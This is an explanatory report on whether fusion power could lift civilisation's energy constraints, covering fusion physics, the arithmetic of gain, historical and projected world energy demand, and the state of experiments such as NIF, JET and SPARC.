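# Fusion power, the energy constraint on civilisation, and long-run energy growth

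## What an energy constraint is and how fusion would supply energy

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, releasing energy. It powers the Sun, and physicists have tried since the 1940s to use it to generate electricity on Earth. Private firms have since joined them, with almost $10 billion of investment over the past decade, according to *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026). No fusion plant yet supplies a grid. Much of fusion's appeal comes from its fuel. A gram of the usual mixture would release as much heat as burning about eleven tonnes of coal, and one of its two ingredients comes from ordinary water. For these reasons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called fusion "potentially unlimited" in presenting its *World Fusion Outlook 2024* (2024).

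Would working plants, then, end the energy constraint on civilisation? The question has no single answer, because "energy constraint" can mean four different things.

A fuel limit applies when there is too little fuel. Importers of natural gas faced one in 2026, when disruption in the Strait of Hormuz held up deliveries and some regions introduced emergency measures to save energy. A cost limit applies when fuel is available but buyers cannot afford it. High gas prices held back demand from European industry in 2025, for example. A build-rate limit applies when fuel and money are available but construction is too slow. Construction began worldwide on a little over 12 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2025, and at that pace it would take about 270 years to build enough to match today's electricity use. A heat limit could apply even to a civilisation with free, unlimited power, because nearly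 all the energy people use ends up as heat, and using more could eventually warm the planet harmfully.

The four limits overlap in practice, since a fuel shortage usually reaches customers as a high price. But easing one does not necessarily ease the others. Cheap fuel does little to help if the power station costs too much to build, and a cheap power station still adds heat. Anyone who claims that fusion would end the energy constraint therefore has to show that it would remove each limit.

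### Units, primary energy and firm power

Energy is an amount and power is the rate at which people or machines use it. An LED bulb draws about 10 watts and a kettle about 2,000 watts, or 2 kilowatts (kW). Running the kettle for half an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy. A large power station delivers about a gigawatt (GW), which is a billion watts, and a terawatt (TW) is the output of a thousand such stations. Statisticians measure the energy use of whole countries in terawatt-hours (TWh) or exajoules (EJ), and one exajoule is about 278 TWh.

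World energy supply passed 600 EJ in 2025, according to the annual *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) from the Energy Institute, a professional body. That is about 167,000 TWh, or an average of 19 TW. For a population of eight billion, it is a little over 2 kW per person, about the power of an electric kettle running continuously. Other estimates are closer to 180,000 TWh and 20 TW, and 20 TW is a fair round number. The estimates differ partly because the Energy Institute's total covers commercially traded fuels, as Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026) explains, and so leaves out the firewood and dung that many households gather for themselves.

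All these totals refer to primary energy, which is energy as taken from nature, before any conversion losses. A coal plant burns about 3 kWh of coal for each kWh of electricity (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026, *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*). Across the whole economy, about two-thirds of primary energy is lost as heat before it does anything useful. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, therefore warn against treating the primary total as the amount that clean sources must replace. An electric car, for example, needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car.

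The Energy Institute now counts solar and wind power at their electrical output, but it counts nuclear power at the heat of the reactor, roughly three times the electricity. A fusion plant of the usual design would also make heat first. If statisticians treat it like a fission plant (one that splits heavy nuclei), they will record 100 TWh of its electricity as 250 to 300 TWh, but the same electricity from solar panels as 100 TWh. A fusion-powered world could then appear to use far more energy than a solar-powered one that uses the same amount of electricity. For questions of fuel or cost, this difference is only an artefact of the accounting, but it matters for the heat limit because the fusion plant does release the extra heat.

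The world uses much less electricity than primary energy. It used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of about 3.3 TW, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Evans and Nam put electricity at around 22% of final energy, the energy that reaches consumers in any form. Most planned fusion plants would sell electricity, so they could supply the other 78% mainly as cars, boilers and furnaces switched to electric power. That switch needs investment separate from fusion.

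The timing of supply also matters. Firm power is electricity available whenever customers need it, whatever the weather. In 2025 the European Union had cold spells with little wind, and gas-fired stations had to make up the difference. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) uses this episode to illustrate the value of plants that operators can turn up on demand. A fusion plant would not depend on sun or wind, but its power would be firm only to the extent that the plant ran reliably, which nobody can yet measure.

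### From fuel to electricity

Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed. In practice, this means heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees, which turns it into a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Most planned plants would fuse deuterium and tritium (D-T fusion) because this reaction is the easiest to achieve. According to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (Rafelski and Steinmetz, 2026), the D-T reaction is five or six times as likely at its best collision energy as the fusion of deuterium and helium-3, a light form of helium, is at its own, and the best energy for D-T is about a quarter as high.

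Deuterium and tritium are heavy forms of hydrogen. A deuterium nucleus has one proton and one neutron, and a tritium nucleus has one proton and two neutrons. When they fuse, two protons and two neutrons bind tightly into a helium nucleus, and one neutron is left over. The products have slightly less mass than the original nuclei, and the difference becomes 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, carried by the motion of the helium nucleus and the neutron. A chemical reaction such as burning releases only a few electronvolts at each step, so fusion needs far less fuel to produce the same amount of energy.

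The neutron carries about four-fifths of this energy, 14.1 MeV, and the helium nucleus carries the other 3.5 MeV. The two particles fly apart with equal and opposite momentum, and at equal momentum a particle's kinetic energy is inversely proportional to its mass. The neutron has about a quarter of the helium nucleus's mass, so it has about four times the energy.

Much of a power plant's design follows from how the energy is split between the helium nucleus and the neutron. The helium nucleus has an electric charge, so it stays in the plasma, where it collides with other particles and helps keep the fuel hot. The neutron has no charge, so magnetic fields cannot hold it, and it leaves the plasma almost at once with 80% of the energy. To catch it, engineers plan to surround the plasma with a blanket, a thick layer that contains lithium. The neutrons heat the blanket as they slow down, and their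 reactions with the lithium make new tritium, which hardly exists in nature. Those reactions also release some heat, which raises the plant's output by about 15%.

From there, the plant works like a coal or fission station. A coolant carries heat from the blanket to a boiler, and the steam drives a turbine that turns a generator. With an ordinary steam cycle, about 40% of the heat becomes electricity, and the rest goes into a river, the sea or the air.

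Nobody has yet run a complete blanket of this kind in a power plant. Rafelski and Steinmetz think that harvesting the neutrons' energy while using them to make tritium is harder than getting the fuel to burn, and they see no civilian future for magnetic machines. They are interested in reactions that produce few neutrons, which are much harder to start.

Magnetic confinement is one of the two main ways to keep the hot fuel together. Strong magnetic fields hold a low-density plasma away from the vessel walls, because charged particles tend to spiral along the field lines. The most developed design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which the plasma itself carries an electric current. A magnetic confinement power plant would run for long periods at steady power.

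In inertial confinement, lasers or another driver compress a small fuel pellet so hard and fast that much of it fuses before it can fly apart. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, which gives off X-rays that compress the pellet. A power plant would have to repeat this several times a second.

The denser a fusion plasma is, the less time it needs to hold its heat. For D-T fuel to keep itself hot at about 300 million degrees, its density (in nuclei per cubic metre) multiplied by the time it holds its heat (in seconds) must reach about 1.6 × 10²⁰. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) calculate this figure in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, using a method that the physicist John Lawson worked out in 1955. A magnetic machine with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre would have to hold its heat for 1.6 seconds, while a crushed pellet is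 so much denser that less than a billionth of a second is enough. Neither more density nor more time can make up for too low a temperature, because cold nuclei hardly fuse.

### Gain, and why Q = 1 is not enough

The usual measure of a fusion experiment is its gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. The helium produced carries a fifth of the fusion energy, so at Q = 5 it heats a magnetically confined plasma as much as the outside heaters do. Above Q = 5 the fuel does most of its own heating, and it reaches ignition when it needs no outside heat.

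Q does not count the electricity that the heaters or lasers waste before energy reaches the fuel, or the heat that the turbine cannot convert to electricity. Suppose a magnetic plant feeds 100 units of electricity to its heaters. Wurzel and Hsu take 70% as a typical heater efficiency, so 70 units reach the plasma. At Q = 1, fusion adds another 70, giving 140 units of heat. A turbine that converts 40% of this heat makes 56 units of electricity, 44 fewer than the heaters used.

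Lasers do worse. At 10% efficiency, 100 units of electricity become 10 units of light, and Q = 1 gives 20 units of heat and 8 of electricity. In general, with η for efficiency, the net electricity for each unit that the plant feeds back to itself is

η(turbine) × η(heating) × (Q + 1) − 1.

Wurzel and Hsu call this ratio the engineering gain. With their typical efficiencies it gives the following results.

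| Gain Q | Net electricity per 100 units fed to the heaters, magnetic plant | Net electricity per 100 units fed to the lasers, laser plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −44 | −92 |
| 5 | +68 | −76 |
| 10 | +208 | −56 |
| 20 | +488 | −16 |
| 100 | +2,728 | +304 |

A magnetic plant breaks even on electricity at a Q of about 2.6 and a laser plant at 24. A plant that only breaks even has no electricity to sell, so it wouldn't be worth building. The table also leaves out the electricity needed to refrigerate magnets and pump coolant, and a plant that used half its own output would need twice the machinery for each unit sold. Wurzel and Hsu suggest a rule of thumb that Q multiplied by the heating efficiency should be at least 10, so that about a quarter of the electricity goes back into the plant. That means a Q of roughly 20 for magnetic plants, using a cautious estimate of their heating efficiency, and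 roughly 100 for laser plants. In an update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) add that laser plants will probably have to reach ignition, while magnetic plants may not need to.

As of August 2026, NIF was the only machine to have passed Q = 1 (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*), and it had reached 4.13 by April 2025. By the arithmetic above, even a laser plant with far better lasers than NIF's would lose most of its electricity at that gain. News reports often describe such results as "net energy". Net electricity, the amount left for the grid after the plant has powered itself, is much harder to achieve, and no fusion plant has yet produced it. In June 2026 the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) published a design for a plant that it says would produce net electricity. Some researchers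 told Gibney that they wanted to see results from a working reactor first.

### Growth and doubling times

How much energy fusion would have to supply depends on how fast demand grows, and steady percentage growth is easy to underestimate. Demand that grows by the same percentage every year doubles at regular intervals. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years. The last column below starts from 20 TW.

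| Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase over 100 years | World energy use after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 2.7 times | 54 TW |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2 times | 145 TW |
| 3% | 23 years | 19 times | about 380 TW |

These rates are all ordinary. According to the Energy Institute, world energy demand has grown six-fold in 75 years, an average of 2.4% a year, or a doubling every 29 years. In 2025 it grew by 1.7% by the Energy Institute's estimate and 1.3% by the IEA's, while electricity use grew by about 3%.

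Growth in energy use also makes a fuel stock run out sooner. A stock that would last a million years at today's rate of use would last only about 500 years if use grew by 2% a year. Reaching that point would require using energy some 20,000 times as fast as we do now, and the heat released would stop the growth long before the fuel ran out.

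## How energy use has grown and how far it is projected to grow

### The record since 1800

In 1800 the world used about 6,000 TWh of energy a year, an average of 0.7 TW, and nearly all of it came from burning wood and other plant matter. The world now uses about thirty times as much. The 1800 figure comes from the energy historian Vaclav Smil, whose estimates Our World in Data combines with modern statistics in one series. The figure is rough, but an error of a third would change the average growth rate since 1800 by less than 0.2 percentage points.

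The choice of starting date matters more. Energy use has grown by an average of 1.5% a year since 1800, about 2.2% since 1900 and 2.4% over the past 75 years. The long-run rate is often quoted as 2%, which is fair for the industrial age as a whole. But a century of growth from 20 TW would end at about 90 TW at 1.5% a year and above 210 TW at 2.4%.

Population growth accounts for most of the increase in energy use. Since 1800, population has grown about eightfold, while energy use per person has risen less than fourfold, from roughly 0.7 kW to 2.5 kW. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (Raimi, Joiner and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of projections by the American research institute Resources for the Future, puts world use at the equivalent of 13.4 TW in 2000 and 20.7 TW in 2024. That is growth of 1.8% a year, and population growth again accounted for most of it, at about 1.2 percentage points.

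Energy use per person varies widely around the world average. The average American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kW, compared with around 4 kW in Germany and Japan, a little less in China and about 3 kW in Britain. The rate is just under 1 kW in India, about a third of a kilowatt in Bangladesh and about a tenth in Ethiopia, leaving out the wood that households gather. If everyone lived at the American rate, the world would use more than 70 TW, and at the Japanese rate about 33 TW. Some 730 million people still have no electricity, according to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), and nearly two billion cook with polluting fuels.

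### Why use per person stopped rising in rich countries

Historical estimates from the US Energy Information Administration, which include firewood, put American energy use at about 3.4 kW per person in 1850, 4.2 kW in 1900, 7.6 kW in 1950 and 12 kW in 1973. The rise then stopped, and Americans now use about a fifth less per person than in 1973. The British use about two-fifths less.

In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2021), the American engineer and writer J. Storrs Hall treats the stall in energy use per person as the great lost opportunity of the past half century. He describes a trend that he names the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who remarked that the power obtained from coal had doubled every ten years in the nineteenth century. By Hall's reckoning, the usable energy available to civilisation grew by about 7% a year for some three centuries, with 3% coming from population growth,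 2% from better efficiency and 2% from more energy per person. If energy per person had kept growing at that rate after 1973, Americans would now use about 34 kW each, and the United States alone would use more than 11 TW. Hall blames the stall on regulation, above all of nuclear power, and on a cultural hostility to energy use itself. If he is right, cheap fusion could meet a large unmet demand for energy in rich countries.

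The curve fits less well than it first appears to. In the American figures above, energy use per person grew by only about 1% a year between 1850 and 1973, and the 2% rate describes little more than the quarter century after the Second World War. Useful energy did grow faster than fuel use, as Hall could point out, because a hearth loses most of its heat up the chimney. But an adjustment for efficiency must also cover the years after 1973, when cars, boilers and power stations continued to improve.

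Efficiency is the most common rival explanation. American economic output per person has more than doubled since 1973 while energy use per person has fallen, so each unit of energy now supports about three times as much output. Efficiency explains how the economy could grow without more energy, but not why people didn't use the savings for new, energy-intensive things, as Hall thinks they would have if the price had been low enough.

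Saturation may be one reason demand stopped climbing. A house needs only so much heat, and people have only so many hours to drive; distance driven per American peaked in the mid-2000s. Oil was cheap again from 1986 until the end of the 1990s, and American energy use per person recovered by about a tenth between 1983 and 2000 but did not return to its earlier rate of growth. This suggests that price matters but was not the only thing holding demand down. It is a weak test of Hall's larger claim, because people might respond differently to very cheap electricity than to cheap petrol.

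A third explanation is that rich countries moved their heavy industry abroad. When a British builder buys steel from China, the energy used to make it is counted in China's total. This explains more of the change in Britain than in the United States, which still makes much of what it uses. It cannot explain why world energy use per person also nearly levelled off, rising only from about 2.0 kW in 1973 to 2.2 kW in 2000. Fast population growth in countries that use little energy held that average down. The average then rose to about 2.6 kW by 2024, largely because of China's industrial boom.

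American energy demand may have started growing again. It rose by more than 2% in 2025, the second-fastest rise since 2000 outside recoveries from recession, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. A harsh winter and new data centres contributed, so one year is weak evidence of a trend.

### Energy use and income

Comparing countries is a second way to study demand. Csereklyei, Rubio-Varas and Stern (2016), in *Energy and Economic Growth*, compared 99 countries between 1971 and 2010 and looked at longer records for some of them. They estimated that energy use per person rises by about 0.7% when income per person rises by 1%, which is an income elasticity of about 0.7. Energy use per person is then proportional to income per person raised to the power 0.7. A country that doubles its income per person would use about 1.6 times (2^0.7) as much energy per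 person, and its energy use per dollar would fall by about 19%.

The relation stayed stable over the four decades. Energy use per dollar fell in countries that grew richer but tended not to fall in the others, which suggests that growth itself caused the decline. Relative decoupling, where output grows faster than energy use, is therefore normal as countries develop, but absolute decoupling, where energy use falls while output grows, requires more than growth.

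An average of 0.7 across many countries is compatible with energy use levelling off in a few rich ones. The same study found that countries have converged in how much energy they use per dollar, and the United States, which started well above the international pattern, has been moving towards it. The correlation does not show whether income drives energy use or the reverse, and whether cheaper energy itself raises income is a separate question for growth theory.

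World energy use has recently shown relative decoupling, growing more slowly than the economy. In 2025 the world economy grew by 3.1% while energy use per unit of output fell by nearly 2%, the same pace as in the 2010s. Between 2019 and 2024 the annual improvement had been only 1.3%. The IEA attributes most of that slowdown to China, where the improvement slowed from nearly 4% a year to 0.6% before recovering. If energy use per unit of output kept falling by 2% a year, total energy use would stop growing only if the world economy grew by 2% a year or less.

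### Scenarios to 2050

The most widely used projections come from the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*. The 2026 edition has three main scenarios. Current Policies counts only the laws already in force. Evans (2026) notes in Carbon Brief that this amounts to assuming that governments abandon the rest of their plans. Stated Policies adds measures that governments have developed in detail but not yet enacted. Net Zero Emissions by 2050 starts from a climate target and works back to the changes that would meet it.

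Current Policies has the highest demand of the three scenarios. The IEA stopped using it after 2019 and brought it back in 2025, with world energy demand 90 EJ (15%) higher by 2035, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The main scenarios changed little between the 2025 and 2026 editions, so the 2025 totals are still a good guide. Raimi and colleagues converted them to common units, along with scenarios from seven other organisations, including bp, ExxonMobil and OPEC. World primary energy use in 2050 comes to 23.6 TW under the IEA's Stated Policies and 26.5 TW under Current Policies.

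The second figure is the highest of the fourteen scenarios in their table. The lowest, bp's path to keep warming below 2°C, is 16.9 TW, and the middle of the range is 22.8 TW, about a tenth above today. Four of the fourteen end below the 2024 level. The comparison leaves out scenarios that aim at 1.5°C, which the researchers no longer think plausible. If the growth rate of 2000 to 2024 continued, the world would use about 33 TW in 2050, so all these organisations expect a marked slowdown.

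The income elasticity gives a similar figure. The IEA assumes a population of 9.6 billion in 2050 and an income per person about two-thirds higher than in 2024, so an elasticity of 0.7 implies energy use of about 35 TW. In the Current Policies scenario, energy use reaches 26.5 TW with the same population and income, which corresponds to an elasticity of only about 0.16. Under Stated Policies, energy use per person falls slightly.

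Perhaps two-fifths of this gap comes only from counting solar and wind power at their electrical output. The rest depends on real efficiency gains larger than the historical pattern would predict. For a reader who doubts those gains, 26.5 TW is a middling figure rather than a ceiling.

To avoid the accounting problem, the 2026 *Outlook* puts new emphasis on useful energy, meaning the heat, motion, light or cooling that people receive after losses. By this measure, demand is still growing quickly. According to Evans, cooling is expected to overtake heating in 2026 and account for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade.

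### Electricity, data centres and the 2026 shock

Electricity generation matters more to fusion than total primary energy use, and it grows strongly in every scenario. The world generated about 31,200 TWh in 2024, or 3.6 TW, roughly double the level of 2000. Raimi and colleagues give a range for 2050 of 49,700 to 71,500 TWh, or 5.7 to 8.2 TW. The two scenarios with ambitious climate goals generate the most electricity, and bp's reaches 70,250 TWh despite having the lowest primary energy use of any scenario. A world that saves energy by switching to electric cars and heat pumps would therefore offer fusion a larger market than one that keeps burning oil. Even at the bottom of the range, the added output by 2050 equals that of about 2,100 one-gigawatt plants running continuously. Estimating how much of this fusion might supply requires energy-system models.

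The IEA forecasts that electricity use will grow even faster in the short term, by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, to 30,700 TWh. Use is set to grow by 7% in India and 5.5% in China in 2026, compared with about 2% in the United States and the European Union. High prices are holding down demand in Pakistan and Bangladesh, which rely on imported liquefied gas.

Data centres have attracted much of the attention, partly because of artificial intelligence (AI). The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that they used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. Their use rose by 17% in 2025, or around 70 TWh, while world electricity use rose by about 800 TWh. Industry, household appliances and ordinary commercial buildings accounted for most of the growth. The IEA expects data centres and AI to account for less than 10% of global growth in electricity demand. In the United States, however, they made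 up about half of the growth in 2025 and should do so until 2030. Data centres are a large problem for particular grids, but so far they are a small part of world energy use, at about 0.05 TW.

In 2026 the war in the Middle East also disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. By November the Gulf had lost a total of 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). That is about 27 days of world oil use and five days of world gas use.

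The IEA calls this the largest energy shock in history and added two cases to its *Outlook* in response. The Additional Response Case includes measures that governments are considering but have not yet formally proposed, and the IEA uses the Low Hormuz Case to examine whether the world could manage without the strait. The response to the war could cut global oil demand by more than 4% by 2035 (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*). Four of the five futures in the *Outlook* show only incremental reductions in fossil fuel demand (Beer, 2026, *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*).

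Such a large shock has changed the long-term totals surprisingly little. Demand may really be that robust, since people who lose access to Gulf oil look for other energy instead of giving up driving. But the models also tend to return to their long-run assumptions about population and income after a disruption, whether or not the real economy would.

### The year 2100, and how little energy might be enough

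Few projections go beyond 2050. Climate researchers, who need longer ones to estimate long-run warming, mostly use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines summarised by Riahi and colleagues (2017). Demographers and economists gave each storyline a population and an income path to 2100. Several teams then used energy-system models to work out how much energy the world in each storyline would need, first without any new climate policy.

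Projected energy use in 2100 varies widely across the five storylines. In SSP1, where consumption is modest and efficiency improves rapidly, the world uses roughly as much energy at the end of the century as it does today. In SSP5, where the economy grows very fast on fossil fuels, 7.4 billion people have an average income of about $140,000, and energy demand rises to as much as three times its 2010 level, or about 50 TW. Even then, the average person would use about 7 kW, less than an American uses now. None of the storylines comes near the 93 TW that growth of 2% a year would reach by 2100. They also don't cover growth that continues for centuries, when waste heat becomes the main issue.

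Other researchers have asked how little energy would be enough. Grubler and colleagues (2018), in *A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 °C target*, estimated how much the world would use of services such as warm rooms, journeys and manufactured goods in 2050, and how much energy the best likely technology would need to provide them. For example, a smartphone replaces more than a dozen separate devices and uses a small fraction of their power. The total was 245 EJ of final energy a year, or 7.8 TW, about 40% below the level at the time, and living standards in poor countries would be higher.

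In *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues (2020) estimated the energy needed to give ten billion people a decent life in 2050. Their requirements for each person included about 15 square metres of housing, adequate food, clean water, health care, schooling, and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Supplying these with the most efficient technology available would take 149 EJ of final energy a year, or 4.7 TW, including the energy needed to make the buildings and vehicles. This is less than 0.5 kW per person.

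Both studies are good evidence that decent living standards for everyone do not require far more energy than the world now uses, but poor evidence about how much energy people will choose to use. The second assumes almost equal consumption across the world and the replacement of nearly every building, vehicle and appliance within thirty years, and no rich country has come close to living on so little energy.

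The last three rows of the table give final energy, so they can be compared with one another but not with the rows above.

| Path | Year | Energy use (TW) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical record | 1800 | 0.7 | Primary |
| Historical record | 1900 | 1.4 | Primary |
| Historical record | 1950 | 3.3 | Primary |
| Historical record | 2024 | 20.7 | Primary |
| Lowest of fourteen scenarios (bp, below 2°C) | 2050 | 16.9 | Primary |
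| Middle of the fourteen scenarios | 2050 | 22.8 | Primary |
| IEA Stated Policies (2025 edition) | 2050 | 23.6 | Primary |
| IEA Current Policies (2025 edition) | 2050 | 26.5 | Primary |
| Growth rate of 2000 to 2024 continued | 2050 | 33 | Primary |
| Income elasticity of 0.7, IEA population and income | 2050 | 35 | Primary |
| SSPs without new climate policy | 2100 | about 20 to 50 | Primary |
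| Growth of 2% a year from 2024 | 2100 | 93 | Primary |
| World today | about 2024 | about 14 | Final |
| Grubler and colleagues | 2050 | 7.8 | Final |
| Millward-Hopkins and colleagues | 2050 | 4.7 | Final |

### How far to trust such projections

Extending a trend shows what a growth rate implies, but not whether the rate will last. If data-centre demand kept growing by 17% a year, it would equal the world's present electricity use in about 26 years, which nobody expects. The trend in total energy use is steadier because it averages over thousands of different uses, but even that trend has changed sharply at least once, in the 1970s.

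Scenarios make their assumptions explicit and keep them consistent, so a reader can see, for example, what more electric cars would do to oil demand. But the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) says that none of its scenarios is a forecast, and they come without probabilities. Agreement between organisations' scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisations share much of their data and many of their assumptions. The totals for 2050 also don't show how much energy people would use if it became far cheaper than the modellers expect, which is the case that matters most for claims about fusion.

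Past projections have a mixed record. In 1972 the US Bureau of Mines projected that the United States would use energy at a rate of 6.4 TW in 2000, nearly twice the actual 3.3 TW. Most official forecasts of that time were also too high, because they extended the post-war trend just as it was ending. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins, an advocate of efficiency whom many in the industry dismissed, projected about 3.2 TW, which was much closer.

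Projections can also be too low, especially for individual technologies. Raimi and colleagues note that wind and solar generation grew by more than 18% a year from 2014 to 2024, while the scenarios they compare have it growing by 5% to 9% a year until 2050, which they suspect is too low. They also note that coal use kept rising when earlier outlooks had projected a fall. Nuclear projections can change considerably in a single year. World Nuclear News reports that the Current Policies scenario now has 825 GW of nuclear capacity in 2050, up from 728 GW in the previous edition.

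*Energy in a Finite World* (1981), a study led by the nuclear physicist Wolf Häfele at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, projected that world energy use would rise from about 8 TW in 1975 to 22 TW in 2030 in its low scenario and 36 TW in its high one. The world is now on course for roughly 22 or 23 TW in 2030, close to the low scenario. But that scenario also had nuclear reactors supplying about 5 TW of heat in 2030, more than half of it from fast breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run. Nuclear power today supplies about 1 TW, almost none of it from breeders.

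## What fusion experiments have shown and when plants are expected

Nobody has yet built a complete fusion plant, whereas breeder reactors already existed when Häfele's team counted on them in its projection. The evidence that a fusion plant could work comes from experiments that each addressed part of the problem. A plant needs a high gain, and it must also run for months with few interruptions, withstand the neutrons from its fuel, make its own tritium and have electricity left over to sell. Experimenters have made real progress on gain and running time, but very little on the other three.

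### The National Ignition Facility

On 5 December 2022 NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of light to a target, and fusion released 3.15 MJ. This was the first controlled experiment to pass Q = 1, and NIF had done it ten more times by October 2025. Its record, set on 7 April 2025, is 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of light, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. The 8.6 MJ is about 2.4 kWh, enough to run a kettle for a little over an hour.

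Physicists had argued for decades over whether fusion at the centre of a crushed pellet could heat the surrounding fuel enough for the burn to spread. These shots showed that it could, but they fell far short of producing net electricity. NIF draws some 300 MJ from the grid for each shot, according to Physics World. The record shot released less than 3% of that energy as heat, and a turbine would have recovered about 1% as electricity. A laser this inefficient would need a Q of roughly 360 to break even, according to the formula for engineering gain. Judging NIF by its electricity use is a little unfair, because its designers wanted powerful pulses for nuclear weapons research and did not try to make the laser efficient.

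A laser plant would need a more efficient laser, a much higher gain and a far higher firing rate. NIF fires about 400 shots of all kinds a year. A plant firing ten shots a second, each releasing 250 MJ, would produce 2.5 GW of heat and about 1 GW of electricity, part of which would power the lasers. Each shot would release about thirty times as much energy as NIF's record shot, and the plant would use 864,000 targets a day.

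Those shots would also have to be reliable. In February 2025 the target design that later set the record yielded only 5.0 MJ from almost the same laser energy. The laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery. A plant would need a good target every tenth of a second.

Wear is a problem even at NIF's low firing rate. NIF's director, Brunton (2026), reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that debris had damaged the final optics and that the laboratory had temporarily cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 MJ to 1.9 MJ. An upgrade planned for 2032 would raise the maximum to 2.6 MJ. The laboratory expects the upgrade to produce fusion yields above 30 MJ, a Q of about 12.

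### JET's final record

The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in Oxfordshire, released more energy than NIF but at a lower gain. EUROfusion's *Breaking New Ground* reports that one pulse in JET's last campaign, before it closed at the end of 2023, produced 69 MJ over six seconds from 0.21 milligrams of fuel. Fusion power averaged about 11.5 MW, and Q was 0.37. JET reached its highest gain, 0.64, in 1997, when it produced 16 MW of fusion power from 25 MW of heating, but that peak lasted about 0.15 seconds, according to Physics World's *Fusion energy record smashed by Joint European Torus facility*.

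The later result had a lower gain, but the 2023 team was preparing for ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in France. The team repeated the result in several pulses inside a metal wall like ITER's. In other pulses, it made the edge of the plasma radiate its heat over the whole wall instead of depositing it on a narrow strip. These pulses yielded 22 MJ over seven seconds, less than a third of the record, though they differed from the record pulse in other ways too.

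JET is the best evidence so far that a tokamak can burn D-T fuel predictably for several seconds. It could not run much longer because its copper magnets, which drew hundreds of megawatts, heated up. It had no blanket to make tritium, and such short runs are a poor guide to how a wall would hold up under years of neutrons.

### The longest runs

Machines with superconducting magnets can run for much longer. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST held a plasma at 50 million degrees for 1,337 seconds, or about 22 minutes (Nuclear News, *WEST claims latest plasma confinement record*, 2025). A few weeks earlier China's EAST had run for 1,066 seconds at nearly 70 million degrees. A tokamak usually drives its plasma current with a transformer, which can do so only for a limited time. WEST and EAST drove the whole current with radio waves and microwaves instead, which is good evidence that a tokamak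 can avoid that limit.

Stellarators use twisted outer coils to shape their magnetic field, so the plasma needs no large current of its own. The largest, Wendelstein 7-X in Germany, sustained a plasma for 480 seconds in 2023 and for 360 seconds at higher power in 2025.

None of these runs produced useful fusion power. The operators used no tritium, and the plasmas in WEST and EAST were cooler than a D-T plant would need. *Investigating long-duration plasma operation with the international multi-machine database* (Litaudon, Lerche and colleagues, 2025) compares 238 pulses from ten tokamaks and two stellarators. It scores each pulse by its triple product, the density times the temperature times the time the plasma holds its heat. JET's D-T plasmas held a value of about 0.5 atmosphere-seconds for five seconds. Wendelstein 7-X held 0.077 for 24 seconds. ITER's target is 7 to 12 for more than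 100 seconds.

Across the database, performance fell as duration rose from about one second to 100. The researchers attribute this mostly to the choice of machines. Long runs tend to happen in small devices at low density, with heaters that warm the electrons more than the nuclei. If they are right, a large machine could have both high performance and long duration. But the plasma in the Korean tokamak KSTAR slowly deteriorated during a 102-second run, and such problems may appear only in long runs. ITER should be the first machine to combine high performance and long duration at full scale.

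### The machines now under construction

The tokamak closest to testing high gain is SPARC, which CFS is building in Massachusetts. In August 2026, the company's chief executive called it "about 80% complete" (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Later that month, CFS said it would start operating SPARC "in coming months", beginning with simple low-power plasmas.

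SPARC relies on strong magnets. The pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and fusion power at a given temperature rises with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field can therefore give sixteen times the fusion power from the same volume. SPARC's field of 12.2 tesla is more than twice ITER's, so SPARC can be far smaller. CFS designed it for a Q above 10 and says this leaves a wide margin for reaching Q = 1. According to Shankland, who writes for CFS, the plasma physicists who reviewed the early plans doubted only that the company could make the magnets. CFS has since tested 13 of the main magnets.

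That is a good reason to expect Q > 1, though it comes from a company that needs investors. A magnet tested alone is also not exposed to the sudden forces and heat loads of a working tokamak. Even if SPARC fully succeeds, much of what a power plant needs will remain untested, because its pulses should last only about ten seconds and it has no tritium-making blanket or turbine. CFS plans to add these in ARC, a 400 MW plant in Virginia, in the early 2030s. It has sold more than a billion dollars' worth of ARC's future electricity to Google and the Italian energy company Eni. In June 2026 it published five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics.

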